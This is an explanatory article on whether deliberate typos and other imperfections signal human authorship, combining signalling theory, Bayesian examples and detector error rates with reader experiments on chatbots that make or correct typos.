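# Deliberate imperfection in writing: whether it signals a human author, and what it does to AI-text detection

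## What counts as an imperfection, and how text is judged human or machine

Deliberate imperfection in writing is the practice of leaving or adding small faults, such as typos, hedges and rough phrasing, so that readers will believe a person wrote the text. Suppose a tenant gets this email from a letting agent: "The boiler has lost it's pressure again, so I've booked Dave for Thursday." The wrong apostrophe in "it's" reassures the tenant, who reasons that a chatbot would have written "its", so the agent must have typed the message.

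A signal is a feature from which a reader infers something hidden. Here the signal is the misplaced apostrophe, from which the tenant infers that a person wrote the email. Is that inference sound, given that anyone can ask a chatbot to misplace an apostrophe? Does it make the tenant think better of the agent, or does the agent just seem careless? And if the tenant pastes the email into an AI-text detector, does one wrong apostrophe change the result?

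### Five kinds of imperfection

An imperfection is any departure from polished prose, whether or not it is a mistake. For example, a hedge can be accurate, and a message without capitals may suit its reader.

Typing errors are slips by a writer who knows the word, such as "teh" for "the", or "pisitive" for "positive" because i is next to o on the keyboard. Errors of spelling or grammar, such as "definately" or "your late", come from not knowing the correct form or not stopping to think about it. Boland and Queen (2016), in *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, called confusions between words that sound alike "grammos" and argued that readers explain them differently from typos. A reader will put "teh" down to haste, but may wonder whether someone who writes "to" for "too" knows the difference. When 83 American readers rated emails from would-be housemates, both kinds of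 error lowered their opinion of the writer.

A visible correction leaves both the error and its repair on the page. In chat, it is usually a typo that the writer corrects in a later message. In *Imperfectly Human*, for example, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) had a chat agent write "helo" and then "*help". In an email, it might read "Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday". Unlike an uncorrected typo, a visible correction shows the writer noticing the error.

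Hedges, expressions such as "maybe", "I think" or "as far as I know" that soften a writer's commitment to a claim, are hard to classify as human or machine. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people to rewrite chatbot answers to sound less human. Participants often removed words like "maybe" because they saw doubt as a human capacity. Yet chatbots also hedge a great deal. *READER* (2026) describes a detection method in which a language model gives reasons for its verdict. The prompt lists careful hedging followed by a confident wrap-up as a sign of AI, but counts uncertainty, irritation and self-repairs such as "wait" or "actually" as human. Whether a hedge seems human probably depends largely on whether the doubt is about something specific.

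The remaining kind of imperfection is informal wording and formatting, such as "yeah", "gonna", a sentence that starts in lower case, or a missing greeting. Contractions also belong here, since *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) notes that AI output often uses "do not" instead of "don't" and uses fewer first-person pronouns than people do. In the rewriting exercise by Cheng and colleagues, one edit changed "Yeah, but" to "I agree. However,".

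Most of these imperfections can be accidental or deliberate, and the finished text looks the same either way. In *Contrariwise*, a column in *The Saturday Evening Post*, Hollandbeck (2026), the magazine's editor, says that any typo in the magazine is a real mistake he failed to catch, and that finding one in print is painful. He also reports that people now add typos on purpose to prove that they did not use AI. He is unimpressed, because a chatbot user can just ask for one misspelled word in every 2,000.

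Errors can also be more or less intentional. A writer may spot a typo before sending and decide to leave it. Another may write "u" for "you" because friends do, without trying to prove anything. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022) classes such mannerisms separately from typing slips and gaps in knowledge. The tenant's view of the apostrophe assumes that the agent made the error by accident. If the agent put it there on purpose, a person may still have been involved, but the error is no longer evidence that this person wrote the rest.

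### Humanness, authenticity and credibility

Readers can draw several conclusions from the same typo, and researchers measure them separately. Perceived humanness is how strongly a reader believes that a person rather than a machine wrote the text. To measure it, Bluvstein and colleagues combined the answers to four questions about the chat agent into one score. The questions were how human it seemed, how likely it was to be a bot or a human, whether it would get a joke, and whether it ever got tired at work.

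Perceived authenticity is how far a reader believes that the text is the sender's own and sincerely meant. A text written entirely by a human can still lack it, as when a secretary writes the boss's condolences. According to *A Proposed Model of Self-Perceived Authenticity of Social Media Influencers*, most definitions of authenticity in media research are broader, and include trustworthiness and accuracy as well as sincerity, originality and spontaneity. Trustworthiness and accuracy fit better under credibility, which is how far a reader trusts the writer's competence and honesty, and therefore the writer's claims. Witchel and colleagues write that a source's credibility is usually divided into expertise, benevolence and integrity.

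A customer might ask an online pharmacy whether two medicines are safe together and get the reply "yeah shoud be fine to take both i think". The customer may feel certain that a person typed this, and even that the person meant it kindly, but it would be unwise to rely on the advice. The same features that make the reply seem human also make it less credible.

Readers can also find a message professional but doubt its sender's sincerity. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports a survey in which Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals versions of a congratulatory email and told them how much AI had helped. With little help, 95% found a supervisor's message professional and 83% found the supervisor sincere. With heavy help, 69 to 73% still found the message professional, but only 40 to 52% found the supervisor sincere.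 In a post that Willison (2026) quoted, the investor Paul Graham wrote that reading an email signed by a human but written by an AI "feels like being lied to" and makes him think less of the author.

Graham's remark shows how one judgement can lead to others. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that telling readers about AI authorship lowered their ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, most of all in emotional and personal writing. A typo that convinces the reader of a human author might prevent that drop, but it might also make the sender seem careless. Nicole Ellison, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told the magazine *Time* that people used to take typos, in online dating for example, to mean that the writer was uneducated or did not care, but that now a typo "maybe signals that you actually do care",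 because the writer took the time (reported by Hindi, 2026, in *Does a typo prove you're human?*).

Mistakes can also make other messages in the same medium seem more authentic. In Lee, Lee and Choi's *Is the message the medium?* (2020), participants who saw real Twitter blunders by politicians rated politicians' tweets in general as more authentic than did participants who read about ordinary Twitter use. The effect was more likely among participants who blamed the blunders on Twitter than among those who blamed the politician's character.

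### How a language model writes, and why the result is smooth

A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A common word tends to be a single token, while a misspelling often breaks into several. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Thanks for your", it might give "help" 40%, "patience" 15% and the first piece of "hlep" almost nothing. The program then picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

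The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, which adjusts it to better predict each next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. That text is full of typos, but people misspell different words in different ways, while they largely share the correct forms. At almost any point in a sentence, the correct form is therefore far more probable than any particular error. As a result, a model that mostly picks probable tokens makes fewer such errors than many of the people whose writing it learned from.

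Further training smooths the prose again. Developers next train the model on example answers to make it more helpful, safer and better at formatting, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes how this step can narrow the variety the model gained in pretraining. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) studied the effect in fiction by having models continue human stories from three sources, which ranged from professional literary fiction to a public platform. The human stories differed considerably in style between sources, but in the continuations by fully trained models those differences shrank by more than 90%, toward a single style that the paper calls "coherent, readable, and conventionally well-formed".

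All this describes a model's default output, which a prompt can easily change. A model can write "it's" for "its", and telling it to write like a tired student on a phone makes lower-case sentence openings, dropped words and typos more likely.

### Readers, detectors and watermarks

Human readers judge a text by its style, its content and what they know of the sender. For example, they may notice that a phrase does not fit the person who supposedly wrote it.

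Detectors that examine finished text score it from the words alone, for example by using a language model to measure how predictable the words are, or by applying patterns learned from labelled human and machine samples. They can test text from any source, but they rely on differences in style that a writer or a prompt can change.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that an operator adds to a model's word choices and that a detector with the key can test for. Watermarks can identify text only from models that use them, and the absence of a watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

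Most readers are poor at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, in which accuracy on self-descriptions was 50 to 52%, when guessing would give 50%. It puts accuracy after training at about 55%. However, people who use language models daily for their own writing identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 Vermont students, over 90% of whom felt that they could at least sometimes tell. Asked how, some pointed to errors, which they saw as a sign of clumsy technology, while others thought a lack of errors suggested a machine. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that such judgements often rest on a mismatch between the text and its setting. For example, dashes bothered one student because they looked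 out of place in an informal conversation. If so, the agent's apostrophe reassures the tenant partly because it appears in a hurried email about a boiler, and the same apostrophe in a legal notice might have made the tenant suspect a scam.

Some detectors treat errors as direct evidence of human authorship. *Who Wrote This?* (2024) hypothesizes that human texts contain more grammatical errors than machine texts. Its method has a language model correct the text and takes a small change as a sign of machine authorship. Like most of the field, the paper assumes that each text has one kind of author. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) defines detection as a function that returns 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one, with no value for mixed cases such as an email that a person drafted and a chatbot tidied.

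### Measuring a detector's mistakes

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which way a detector errs, so researchers report two rates: the true-positive rate, which is the share of machine texts correctly marked as machine-written, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts wrongly marked as machine-written. Most detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the cut-off catches more machine texts but also wrongly marks more human ones, so a true-positive rate means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

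AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance over all cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.1, the machine text scores higher in three of the four pairs of one machine and one human text, and the AUROC is 0.75.

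A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low false-positive rate. For example, a detector might score 5% of human texts, perhaps very formulaic ones, above every machine text, and all other human texts below every machine text. Its AUROC would be 0.95. But a false-positive rate of 1% would require a cut-off among those formulaic human texts, so the detector would catch no machine text.

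The share of accusations that are false also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-written. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human essays. About one accused student in ten is innocent, though the false-positive rate is only 1%. If only 10 of the essays were machine-written, the same detector would make 8 correct accusations and about 10 false ones.

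Real false-positive rates can be much higher than 1%, and they vary with the kind of writing. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which overall accuracy was 96% on human-written text but 76% on human text machine-translated into English. If every error led to an accusation, the 900 honest students would face 36 false accusations at 96% accuracy and 216 at 76%.

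Imperfections can change both the true-positive and false-positive rates. If cheats halved the true-positive rate to 40% by adding typos to machine-written essays, and honest essays scored as before, the detector in the first example would make 40 correct accusations and still make 9 false ones. Nearly one in five accused students would then be innocent.

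## Theory: when an error can tell a reader anything

A typo is evidence of a human author only if typos are more common in human messages than in AI messages. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates. The reader's conclusion also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages written by humans, and Bayes' rule combines the two. The same is true of a detector's result.

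### What a typo is worth to a reader

In an invented example, a reader receives 1,000 messages, half written by humans and half by AI. Typos appear in 30% of the human messages and 3% of the AI ones, which is 150 and 15 messages. A message with a typo therefore has a 91% chance of being human (150 out of 165). The remaining messages are 350 human ones and 485 AI ones, so a message without a typo has a 42% chance of being human (350 out of 835). The absence of a typo shifts the initial 50% estimate much less than a typo does, because most human messages have no typos either.

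If p is the share of messages that are human, h the typo rate in human messages and a the typo rate in AI messages, the formula is:

P(human | typo) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)a)

The ratio of h to a, here 10, measures the strength of the evidence. The starting share of human-written messages also matters. If humans write nine in ten of the messages from a friend, a typo raises the chance that a message is human-written to 99%, and even a message without one has an 87% chance. In a junk folder where humans write one message in ten, a typo raises the chance only to 53%.

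Suppose that people who send AI text start adding typos, until 20% of AI messages contain one. The chance that a message with a typo is human falls from 91% to 60%, although human writers have changed nothing. If 30% of AI messages contain a typo, typos are equally common in both groups and the reader learns nothing from one. Above 30%, a typo would suggest a machine. If the share reaches 45%, a message with a typo has only a 40% chance of being human.

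Human writers can also change their habits and leave more typos in. If 60% of human messages contain typos and the AI rate stays at 3%, a clean message has only a 29% chance of being human. If 90% of human messages contain typos, the chance falls to 9%. People who still proofread therefore look more like chatbots and have more reason to stop. If AI users then add typos at the same rate, a clean message is no longer suspicious, but everyone's prose is worse without anyone having gained from it.

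This reader knows the true rates, but real readers have to guess them, and their guesses may be out of date. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. A reader who assumes an AI typo rate of 3% when it is really 20% will be 91% sure that a human wrote a text with a typo, when they should be only 60% sure.

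### Costs that keep senders honest

A chatbot can produce typos on request, so typos stay rare in AI text only if few users ask for them. Signalling theory concerns when people refrain from faking a signal. Its best-known economic version, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), deals with employers who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring. They can observe indices, such as age, which the applicant cannot change, and signals, such as education, which the applicant can change.

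In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education adds nothing to their productivity. An amount y of it costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will choose no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so if y* is above 1. More productive workers will choose y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so if y* is below 2. At a y* of 1.5, for example, only the more productive workers study, and the employer is right to believe that education indicates productivity. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer could not use it to tell them apart.

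In the case of typos, the productive workers correspond to people who type their own messages, and the others to machine users, who pass off a chatbot's text as their own. The reward is that the reader believes a person wrote the message. People who type make typos without trying, and even save the effort of proofreading, while a machine user has to add a few words to a prompt or misspell a word by hand. Typos therefore take machine users more effort, as the theory requires. But the difference is only seconds, and one prompt can serve for thousands of messages, so it will deter only those who hardly care whether they seem human.

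Polished writing once met Spence's condition much better. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models were common, tailoring an application to the job by one more standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Once language models were widespread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted completion.

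Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without any written signal, and the simulated employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation isolates the effect of losing the signal and does not describe what later happened on the site. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion there after the site introduced an AI writing tool. Still, employers lost a signal that took applicants real work to produce, and a typo is a poor replacement because it takes no work to make.

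### Whether embarrassment makes a typo honest

One could object that typos do harm writers, by making them look careless. In *Mate Selection* (1975), the biologist Amotz Zahavi gave the classic argument that this kind of harm keeps signals honest. He argued that a peacock's tail attracts females because it is a handicap. Long, bright plumes make the bird easier for predators to see and catch, so a male that has survived with them has passed a test. By analogy, a writer who is willing to look careless has given up an appearance of care that a fraud would want to keep.

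The analogy fails because the same tail would burden a weak peacock more than a strong one, while a typo damages a machine user's image no more than anyone else's, and may damage it less if the user is a scammer with a false name and no reputation to protect. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's idea even for animals. They point to theoretical work showing that a burden on the honest signaller is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Honesty can instead depend on differences in how much a signal burdens or benefits each signaller. Differences in benefit don't make a typo an honest signal either, because a scammer has at least as much to gain from seeming human as a letting agent does.

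The damage a typo does to the writer's image may still reveal something else. Donath (2007), in *Signals in Social Supernets*, notes that a costly signal is reliable only about the resource it uses up. An expensive car guarantees that its owner is wealthy, though the owner may hope it also suggests good looks. A typo uses up some of the writer's apparent competence, so at most it shows that the writer has some to spare.

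### Convention and control

Donath distinguishes signals that require the quality they indicate from signals that rest on convention. Only a strong person can lift a 500-pound weight, but anyone can type 24 instead of 62 as their age in an online profile. An accidental typo starts as a by-product of typing on a keyboard, not as a convention. But software can produce typos too, and once people add them to show that they are human, their meaning depends on a shared understanding, as it does with the age in the profile.

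Conventional signals can still work if people punish their misuse. Anyone can buy a siren and put it on a car, but society penalizes drivers who do so without authorization. A fake typo looks exactly like a real one, so it is hard to see who would penalize it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* lists three qualities that make a signal seem costly: difficulty of faking, verifiability, and some sacrifice. A handwritten apology does better on all three than a text message. A typo involves a small sacrifice of dignity, but it is neither difficult to fake nor verifiable.

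Under warranting theory, which Walther and Parks proposed in 2002, information has high warranting value if the reader thinks it is "immune to manipulation by the person to whom it refers". *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues, 2009) quotes this wording and tests the theory with invented Facebook profiles, in which the owner's statements and friends' comments could conflict. When 125 participants judged the owner's physical attractiveness, the friends' comments outweighed the owner's statements. An earlier test with 115 students, on how outgoing the owner seemed, also supported warranting, but other explanations fitted those results too.

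By this standard a typo should count for little, because the sender fully controls it. Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, notes that people writing online can edit, delete and rewrite before they send, whereas in conversation they cannot take back a stumble. But warranting value depends on what the reader believes, and a reader who assumes that nobody would choose to look careless will treat the typo as something the sender did not control. Similarly, in research on impressions that Walther and colleagues review, people give extra weight to unflattering information because they expect others to present themselves well. A typo can therefore persuade readers as long as they don't know that people add typos deliberately.

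The tenant with the broken boiler would have better evidence if the agent phoned from the number on the tenancy agreement, or if Dave turned up on Thursday. *Synthesized Social Signals*, by Im, Tandon and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to social media. It proposes that profiles display signals computed from the account's whole history, because a history is harder to fake than a self-description.

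### Who can afford an error

People secure in their position sometimes avoid signals that others rely on. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this countersignalling in *Too cool for school?* and illustrate it with a job interview. Applicants of low, medium and high ability are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer. Medium- and high-ability applicants have good school grades and can mention them freely, but low-ability applicants would have to lie. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends high-ability applicants, criticizes low-ability ones, and is equally likely to do either for medium-ability ones.

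Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades. The interviewer then values an applicant who mentions grades at 700. A medium applicant who keeps quiet will be taken for high or low depending on the boss's recommendation, which averages 650, so speaking is better. A high applicant can count on a good recommendation, and so gets 900 by keeping quiet but only 700 by speaking. Low applicants gain nothing by lying as long as lying reduces their payoff by at least 300. Each applicant's best choice therefore matches what the interviewer believed. The boss need not be perfectly reliable. If the recommendation is wrong for a quarter of low and high applicants, a high applicant still averages 712.5 by keeping quiet.

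Feltovich and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory with two games, only one of which included such outside information. At first, participants played both games in almost the same way. Over time, those playing high types countersignalled often in the game with outside information and hardly ever in the other.

In email, proofreading takes the place of mentioning grades, and what the reader already knows about the sender takes the place of the boss. A senior partner at a law firm can reply "thx looks fine, pls sned" without anyone doubting that she can spell. A trainee who sends the same message in the first week has no record of careful writing to reassure the reader. Such an error indicates the sender's standing more than human authorship, since the partner could have had a chatbot write those words. If people come to expect typos as proof of a human author, providing that proof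 will hurt the trainee's reputation more than the partner's.

Chatbots may widen the gap. In the model of Feltovich and colleagues, making signals easier to send can lead high types to stop using them, so confident people have another reason to do without clean prose now that anyone can produce it. The interview example also depends on lying being difficult for low applicants. A chatbot lets a poor writer produce polished prose with almost no effort, which makes polish less useful to a competent writer whom nobody knows yet.

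Job applicants are often in that position. Galdin and Silbert report that on Freelancer.com, visible characteristics such as reputation on the site accounted for only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Employers still turned to reputation when letters lost their value. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and employers' callbacks rose by 22% after the AI tool arrived, and they note that this shift may favour established workers. A typo in a proposal probably does less harm to an established freelancer than to a newcomer, because the employer has little else to judge the newcomer by.

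Spence's account of indices helps explain a further difficulty for second-language writers. An employer who can see which group an applicant belongs to may set a different standard for each. In Spence's example, the required education is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, though the two groups are equally able. Each standard persists because only the more productive workers in that group meet it. Similarly, a reader may attribute "your late" to haste if the writer's name sounds English, and to poor English if it sounds foreign. The writer with the foreign name then needs cleaner prose to be judged as favorably. A chatbot is the easiest way to produce it, but clean prose also makes readers suspect a chatbot. Spence's model shows that such a double standard can last, but not how often readers apply one to typos.

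### Whether the signal must collapse

The argument that typos will stop working as a signal can be set out in five steps:

1. Readers take a typo as evidence that a person wrote the message.
2. Some people who send AI text gain from seeming human.
3. Adding a typo costs them less than they gain.
4. They therefore add typos, until AI messages contain them about as often as human messages do.
5. Readers notice and stop relying on typos.

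Some evidence suggests that readers rely on such cues and can be misled when machine text contains them. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), AI-written advice on diabetes contained cues that people ordinarily take as signs of a human writer, and participants became worse at telling who had written it. The paper warns that such text could make the honest cues in human writing less reliable.

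The fourth step is the weakest. Errors are easy to fake, but not everyone will necessarily fake them, and most machine users may never think about typos. Spence mentions a similar case in a footnote, where some traits that people could change to impress a lender, such as owning a house, remain informative because changing them would cost more than it brings. In the invented example, if one machine user in ten adds a typo to every message and the rest stay at 3%, the share of AI messages with a typo rises to about 13%, and a message with a typo still has a 70% chance of coming from a human. If only one in a hundred does so, the chance is 88%.

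These averages are less reassuring than they look, because the people who fake errors are the ones with the most to gain. A letting agent arranging a boiler repair has little reason to fake a typo, but a scammer posing as the agent has a strong one. Typos are therefore likely to be most reliable as a sign of a human author when little harm would come from misjudging who wrote the text. Tools that add typos automatically also remove most of the remaining effort of faking them.

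Cover letters on Freelancer.com show that a signal can lose much of its value even when not everyone fakes it. Workers used the site's one-click AI tool for only 16.8% of letters, yet the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. Typos may lose their value as a signal more slowly. Some workers probably used other chatbots too, so the drop likely took more AI use than the 16.8% figure suggests. People also have less reason to fake a typo, because it makes the writer look worse, while a tailored letter makes an applicant look better.

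Readers will not always notice, either. The employers on Freelancer.com reacted within a month, the experienced ones most strongly. But employers eventually see how well a worker performs, and in Spence's model this feedback corrects their beliefs. The tenant may never find out whether the agent used a chatbot, and so may keep trusting apostrophe errors indefinitely. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) similarly argues that readers still trust fluent text as if it were hard to produce, and reports that participants without extra information could not distinguish fluent fabrications from the truth.

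Writers could keep making typos even after typos stopped signalling a human author. Spence describes an outcome in which everyone gets the same education because employers think badly of anyone without it, although it no longer separates good workers from bad. Similarly, if readers treated clean prose as machine-written and typos as inconclusive, writers would have to keep making typos to avoid suspicion.

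Another reply is that some errors are much harder to copy than a misplaced apostrophe. The agent might always write "bolier" and still call the tenant's street by its old name. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) describes how computer programs identify anonymous writers from recurring habits such as punctuation, sentence rhythm and the choice of function words. A tenant with forty old emails from the agent can do something similar just by reading them. To copy the agent's habits, an impostor would need to have seen those emails. Donath reports a similar test on Sconex, a social network for high school students, which asked new users the colour of the third-floor lockers, a question an outsider would struggle to answer.

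Such details are better evidence of who sent a message than of who composed it, because the real agent knows all of them and can give them to a chatbot. Explaining the boiler, Dave, Thursday and the old street name may take as long as writing the email, which would leave little reason to use the chatbot. But if the agent's assistant software can read the mailbox, it can find the details itself, along with forty examples of the misspelling "bolier".

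## Experiments on readers: typing and spelling errors

Researchers have mostly used customer-service chat to test whether readers take typos as a sign that a person wrote the message. In chat, a writer can make a typo and correct it in the next message, which is rare in email.

### Corrected typos in chat

People generally expect typos to put customers off. In a pilot study by Bluvstein and colleagues, 403 people predicted how interested customers would be in dealing with a service agent. The average rating was 5.76 for an agent who made no typos and 3.80 for one who made typos and corrected them. Only 18% could think of a situation in which typos might help.

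Seven experiments followed, bringing the total to 3,399 participants. They used the humanness questions described earlier, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, 385 people chatted live with "Angela", a scripted program that asked them personal questions, such as what their big goal in life was. With half the participants, it typed "helo" and then "*help", and soon after wrote "talking" for "taking" and corrected that too. With the other half, it made no typos. In the second experiment, research assistants replaced the program and chatted with 200 people. In the third, 301 people saw a screenshot of a phone company's agent greeting a customer. In one version, the agent wrote "esle" and corrected it to "else".

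Corrected typos made the agent seem more human each time, and did so again in two later experiments:

| What participants saw | No typo | Corrected typo |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat with a program (385 people) | 3.27 | 3.99 |
| Live chat with a person (200 people) | 3.58 | 4.31 |
| Screenshot of a greeting (301 people) | 2.73 | 5.15 |
| Live chat with a program (518 people) | 3.45 | 4.07 |
| Greeting from an unidentified agent | 3.14 | 4.97 |
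| Greeting from a known human | 3.78 | 5.30 |
| Greeting from a known chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 |

The research assistants who made no typos were real people but scored 3.58, below the neutral point of 4. In the live chats, corrected typos raised the score only to about neutral, so participants were less inclined to see a machine but not convinced that they had met a person. The effect was much larger when participants saw only a greeting, probably because a greeting offers little else to judge by. In another experiment, with 815 people, a corrected typo raised perceived humanness more than the agent's name, gender or photo did.

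To separate the effect of the typos from the effect of correcting them, the experiment with 518 people included a third group, for whom the agent made the same two typos but left them uncorrected. The agent scored 3.50 in that group, about the same as the 3.45 it scored with no typos. Correcting the typos raised the score to 4.07, a gain of about a third of a standard deviation. In an experiment with 391 people and different typos, such as "meat" for "meet", the agent again seemed more human only when it corrected them.

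Overlooked typos do not seem to explain the results. When the researchers asked what typo the agent had made, if any, 38% of participants in the uncorrected group answered wrongly, compared with 15% in the corrected group. Leaving out those who answered wrongly did not change the results.

Bluvstein and colleagues think that a correction humanizes an agent because it shows that the agent is following the conversation and cares about the impression it makes. People tend to believe that machines do neither. A simpler possibility is that participants recognized the asterisk before a corrected word as a habit of people who chat online, without thinking about self-awareness. The experiments do not separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants its chatbot to seem human, since a few lines of code can produce both the typo and the asterisk.

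### Typos that nobody corrects

In two experiments, uncorrected typos made a chatbot seem less human. Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, had a researcher pose as a chatbot and answer questions from a prepared list. They varied whether the answers contained typos and words in capitals, and found that typos lowered perceived humanness. Bluvstein and colleagues add that the typos made the writer seem less intelligent and less socially attractive.

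Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, expected typos to help. They suspected that the typos in earlier work had been too random, so they imitated slips that a 1964 study had found in human typing, such as missing letters and hits on a neighbouring key. Their 228 participants made a mock e-bike booking with a German-language chatbot, which was either plain or humanlike and came with or without typos. The humanlike version called itself Laura, used emoticons and paused as if it were typing. With typos, it opened with "Heloo" and offered bikes in "hannovr".

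The realistic typos lowered the humanness score from 6.50 to 5.76 for the humanlike version and from 4.33 to 3.85 for the plain one, though the second drop could be chance. People also felt less human contact with Laura when it made typos. Participants blamed the developer, who they thought should have improved the chatbot's language skills before releasing it. One commented that typing errors were "a sign of unprofessionalism".

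Part of the drop may come from how Bührke and colleagues measured humanness. Their score combined ratings of how humanlike, competent, conscientious and committed the chatbot seemed. A typo could lower the ratings for competence and conscientiousness without making the chatbot seem more mechanical. The four questions that Bluvstein and colleagues asked do not mention competence, although getting a joke takes some intelligence.

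Two members of the same team later studied the reverse relationship. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether users excuse minor errors by a humanlike chatbot. They did to some extent. Users found an error more normal when the chatbot seemed humanlike, so they were less likely to look for its cause and less dissatisfied with the service. This does not imply that errors make a chatbot seem human.

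The Loebner Prize is a contest in which judges chat by computer with people and programs and try to tell them apart. Some programmers have entered chatbots that make typos on purpose. In *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, Lortie and Guitton (2011) instead studied nine human contestants whom at least one judge took for a machine. Judges made that mistake in 16 of the nine contestants' 57 conversations. The contestants averaged 11.2 mistakes in conversations where the judge recognized them as human, and 19.7 where the judge did not.

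That difference was not statistically significant, though with only nine people a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The contest was also not an experiment, because nobody controlled how many mistakes each contestant made. The judges themselves made about twice as many mistakes in the conversations where they decided they were talking to a machine (18.5 against 9.4), so those conversations may have differed in other ways, such as speed. The contest does not support the idea that typos make a person seem human, and it is only weak evidence that they make a person seem less human.

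### Why the results differ

Separating corrected from uncorrected typos resolves most of the disagreement. In these chat studies, corrected typos made an agent seem more human, while uncorrected typos either made no difference or made it seem less human. It is unclear why uncorrected typos made the agent seem less human in two experiments but not in the live chats run by Bluvstein and colleagues.

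One difference is what participants knew about the agent. Laura told them at once that it was not human, so a typo was unlikely to suggest that a person was typing, and they looked for someone else to blame. Participants had to guess what Angela was. Bluvstein and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing 386 people a greeting that appeared line by line. They described the agent as a new employee, as an AI chatbot, or not at all. A corrected typo raised the humanness score by 1.83 points when the agent's identity was unclear, by 1.52 when participants knew it was human, and by 0.72 when they knew it was a chatbot. Disclosure weakened the effect but did not reverse it, so it probably explains only part of the harm to Laura.

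The date of an experiment may matter as well. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many chatbots were clumsy, and a typo could look like one more malfunction. Today's chatbots rarely misspell anything by accident, so the same typo might now make readers more likely to think the writer is human. The experiments do not settle this. The paper by Bluvstein and colleagues came out in 2024, but participants in its first experiment were told that they were taking part in a project on well-being during COVID-19, so at least some of its data probably predate ChatGPT.

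The difference between chat and finished text matters more for the tenant with the broken boiler. In a chat, the reader sees the message being written, including any corrections, but an email normally shows only what the writer left in. The agent's "it's" for "its" is therefore an uncorrected error, and the good results for "*help" do not apply to it. A visible correction in an email, such as "Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday", might seem more human, but it may also seem like an act, because the writer could have deleted the wrong day.

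### Errors in finished text

Readers of finished text disagree about what an error means. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports the six experiments mentioned earlier, in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, dating and home-rental sites. They did little better than guessing, and neither a bonus for correct answers nor immediate feedback raised their accuracy above 52%. Participants mentioned grammar in 28% of the explanations they gave for their judgements. Some took errors as a sign of a poor AI, and others as a sign of a fallible human.

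To find out which view prevailed, the researchers had 1,300 other people mark self-descriptions that contained grammatical problems. On average, participants were slightly more likely (5%) to attribute a text with such problems to AI, although these texts were 15% less likely to come from AI.

Even readers who correctly treated grammatical problems as a sign of a human writer would have learned little from them. The markers saw such problems in 19.6% of the human texts and 14.8% of the AI texts. In an equal mix of the two, a text with a grammatical problem therefore has a 57% chance of being human. The chance was 91% in the previous section's invented example, where typos were ten times as common in human messages. The experiments used language models from before ChatGPT. Newer models make fewer accidental errors, so an error should now be better evidence of a human writer, unless someone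 asked a model to include it.

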